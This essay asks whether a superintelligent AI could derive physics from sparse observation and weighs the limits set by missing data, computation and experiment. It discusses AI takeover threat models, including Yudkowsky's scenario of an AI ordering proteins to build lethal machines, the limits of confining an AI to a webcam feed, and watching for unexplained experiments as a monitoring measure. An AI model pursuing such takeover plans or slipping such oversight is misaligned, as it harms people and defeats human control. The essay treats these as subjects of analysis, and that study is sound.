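Large language models, which are central to the current debate on AI risk, learn from a large share of everything people have published. They can read about general relativity in a textbook instead of having to infer it from a falling apple. The limits on what everyday footage can reveal therefore affect only some claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task.

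### A webcam or a library

The limits matter most for a claim about containment. Suppose that developers build a powerful AI from scratch, show it only a webcam feed, and hope that it will be harmless because it knows so little. The AI could learn a lot from the footage about shapes, motion and the camera, but it could not work out the list of elementary particles, and it would have at most a hint of quantum mechanics. The precaution would therefore keep some knowledge from the AI, whereas it would be useless if three frames were enough to fix the laws of physics. But these gaps in its knowledge would not make the arrangement safe, because the developers would have to give the AI tasks and read its answers to get any use out of it, and it could learn about the developers from every exchange.

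Another claim that depends on the thought experiment is that a superintelligence could discover physics beyond the Core Theory just by thinking harder about ordinary observations. Decoupling makes this very unlikely. Scientific archives are more promising because they contain data from instruments built to find small effects, and people may well have overlooked something in that data.

Most arguments for AI risk depend on neither claim. An AI would need only established physics to write malicious software, manipulate people or pursue goals its developers never intended.

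titotal accepts much of this in a follow-up to the 2023 rebuttal, which restricts the argument about video frames to certain kinds of confined AI. An AI with internet access can look up general relativity and every other law that matters in daily life. It would probably need new experiments to find a theory of everything, but titotal doesn't think it would need such a theory to take over the world. Its difficulties would be the cost of calculating what the known laws imply, and the time and risk involved in running experiments.

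A library also contains measurements. An AI can read in one sentence how far Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's theory, a number that took astronomers many decades of telescope observations to establish.

### Powerful technology without new physics

Decoupling prevents an AI from learning about heavy particles by observing everyday life, but it also makes that knowledge unnecessary for most purposes. If Carroll is right that physicists already know the laws underlying everyday life, chemistry, biology and engineering need no others.

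The errors in existing calculations show how little chemistry would gain from a deeper theory. In a comparison that titotal cites, one of the more accurate methods for calculating the electronic properties of crystals was off by 8% for diamond. That relative error is about 40 trillion times as large as the error from leaving the weak force out of calculations for hydrogen. Materials designers would benefit from better approximations, but not from a complete list of particles.

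The designers of nuclear weapons needed only the physics of the energies they were using, so these weapons are not a counterexample, even though nobody in 1890 could have built one without discovering new physics. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 MeV, some 50 million times as much energy as burning a carbon atom. The designers succeeded in 1945, almost two decades before anyone proposed quarks and 38 years before the discovery of the W boson.

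Engineers have found the heavier elementary particles much harder to exploit because they decay almost at once. Muons, for example, can make hydrogen nuclei fuse at room temperature, but the fusions a muon causes before it decays release less energy than it takes to produce the muon. An undiscovered particle might be more useful, especially if it were stable. Decoupling doesn't rule out such a particle, but it means an AI would probably need specialised equipment to find it.

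Some technologies could be dangerous without requiring high energies or new physical laws. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) gives the example of ice-nine, a fictional form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more of itself, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. Whether such a substance can exist depends on known physics, specifically how water molecules fit together. The oceans have never frozen this way by chance, but as Nielsen points out, this is little evidence about whether someone could design the crystal deliberately.

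Nielsen also asked what would happen if a single electron with an energy of 10⁶⁰ eV hit the Earth. That is as much energy as the Sun emits in 13 million years. Physicists disagreed about the answer, partly because it might require a theory of quantum gravity. An AI that wanted to cause harm would have little reason to solve this problem first.

### Whether short laws make experiments unnecessary

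In an online discussion of how much a superintelligence could discover, one commenter argued that our best laws of physics fit on a postcard. Experiments were needed to establish these laws, but the commenter suggested that further experiments mainly save computing time. Others answered that the laws describe how things change, not what exists to begin with. Even with enough computing power to derive biology from physics, they said, you would have to know what a dog is to say anything useful about dogs. The first commenter agreed that a superintelligence would have to collect some data, but doubted that it would need nearly as many experiments as people do.

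The postcard supplies only one of three things that a prediction requires:

prediction = laws + present state of the system + calculation

The present state of the world can take far more information to describe than the laws of physics. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits because there are four possible kinds. Uncompressed, the genome takes up about 775 megabytes, or 775,000 times the kilobyte that one of titotal's readers allowed for the laws of physics. Those laws are equally consistent with the genomes of sheep and wheat, and with countless genomes that have never existed.

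Nielsen makes the same argument about medicine. With a perfect theory of everything and unlimited computing power, one might deduce that molecules like DNA are possible, but not that human bodies use them. That fact depends on the history of life, so it has to be learned by observation. Climate science, psychology and astrophysics also depend heavily on facts of this kind.

An AI trained on the literature already has many of these facts, including reference genomes and the measured properties of thousands of materials. This supports the first commenter's guess that it could manage with fewer experiments. But the literature usually lacks information about particular objects. titotal notes that even with a perfect solution of the equations, nobody could calculate the exact electronic properties of a given block of silicon without knowing its temperature and impurities.

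titotal gives a more extreme example, in which an AI has to guess a password after chatting with its owner for a week. The AI finds a note that the password is the name of the owner's first cat. But the family adopted the cat from someone else, who had already named it, so the chat contains almost no information about the name. This is the third of Yudkowsky's own limits on inference: a bit carries no information about something with which it is uncorrelated.

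### The cost of calculating the consequences

Even where the laws and the starting conditions are known, the calculation may be impossible. titotal, a computational physicist, illustrates this with Schrödinger's equation, which governs the electrons in ordinary matter. Because electrons repel each other, one cannot solve the equation for each electron separately. The solution has to assign a number to every possible arrangement of all of them. With K grid points in each of three directions and N electrons,

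numbers to store = K^(3N)

Ordinary salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. Storing the joint wavefunction of these electrons on a very coarse grid, with K = 10 points along each axis, requires 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists avoid this by approximating. The most popular method, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons instead of every arrangement. titotal compares a simple version of it, called LDA, with a more accurate method called GW. The time that LDA takes grows roughly as N³ and the time for GW as N⁴, where N now counts only the outer electrons. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, the times are roughly:

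| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

titotal's test case is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a crystal cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED. LDA often gets it wrong by a factor of two or more. The best version of GW in titotal's comparison, which dates from 2006, is much better but still misses zinc oxide by 11%. titotal concludes that no known method can guarantee an accuracy of 1% for an arbitrary crystal.

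The commenter who thought that experiments mainly save computing time was right in a sense, but the saving can be enormous. Growing a crystal and measuring its band gap gives the result of a calculation that no computer could do exactly. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that many systems are computationally irreducible, so nothing, including AI, can predict them faster than by simulating every step. He adds that much of science and technology deals with the exceptions, where shortcuts exist.

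This weakens titotal's argument, because an engineer can also choose to work with the exceptions. A device needs only one crystal that works, so its designer doesn't need 1% accuracy for every crystal. As titotal describes, researchers already use rough calculations to reject most of a long list of candidate materials, then test the rest in the laboratory. There are also ways to make predictions without solving Schrödinger's equation. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins after learning from more than 100,000 shapes that experimenters had already determined. Those past experiments took the place of an impossible calculation, but there would be no such records for a machine unlike anything that exists.

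The dispute matters most for scenarios in which an AI gets a new technology right almost at once. In one of Yudkowsky's, an AI orders proteins from laboratories by email and has someone mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which eventually produces machines that kill everyone at the same moment. Decoupling is no objection to this scenario, because it needs no new fundamental physics. titotal divides it into five steps and estimates a more than 99% chance that at least one cannot be computed in practice, meaning that the AI could not complete the step within a few tries and with hardly any experiments. This figure is a guess about fields outside titotal's own, and nobody has shown where the limits of approximation lie for any of the steps.

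titotal does not conclude that an AI takeover is impossible, since an AI could choose an easier plan or run the experiments it needed. But experiments take time and can go wrong, and people might notice them. titotal therefore suggests that watching for unexplained experiments could be an important safety measure. This would be harder if AI systems ran laboratories routinely. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, some research teams are already developing systems in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out.

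Surprising consequences of known laws can also be discovered without experiments. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Its inventors found it by thinking about existing ideas in mathematics and computing. Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to discover many new phenomena this way, but also points out how hard it can be. As of 2023, physicists had not derived even the standard equations for flowing water from Schrödinger's equation alone.

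### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a test of artificial general intelligence that resembles the apple thought experiment. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

张, drawing on a report in *Nature*, describes two related attempts. In one, an independent researcher trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. Given descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. But it usually failed, mostly imitating the language of its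 sources without understanding how the phenomena were related.

The other model is talkie, by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. It has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) reports that it was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. Its developers wanted to see whether it could anticipate later discoveries. It cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already in textbooks by 1931.

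Both projects show how hard it is to run such a test fairly. 张 reports that the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, because archives contain wrong dates and digitisation introduces further errors. If even a little later text slips in, a model might repeat a discovery from its training text instead of making it. Anyone who tried to keep an AI ignorant of dangerous science by filtering its training text would face the same difficulty. Hints can also make the test unfair. Machina Mirabilis was given the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity, so a success would have been less impressive than it looked.

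Even a perfectly fair version would not test Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. Text from before 1911 includes special relativity, Riemann's geometry, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A model that passed would show that it can combine the results of centuries of experiment and theory, but not that three frames of video contain enough information to reach the same theory. Failure would not refute Yudkowsky's claim either, because the claim is about a perfect reasoner.

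The test is more relevant to a dispute about whether language models can originate theories. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by generalising from observations, which counts against the view that discovery is a form of data compression. Einstein needed what Zahavy calls a jump from experience to new axioms. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences from Einstein's assumptions, but that its structure prevents it from inventing those assumptions. The failures of small historical models are weak evidence for this. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions, although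 it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

An experiment by Mullainathan and colleagues is closer to the apple example because it used data about motion instead of a library. They gave an AI model the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. According to 张, it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. The orbits contained enough information for an ideal reasoner to find the correct law, which three frames of an apple do not. A planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T², and Kepler found that T² is proportional to r³ for planets around the same star, so the acceleration must fall as 1/r².
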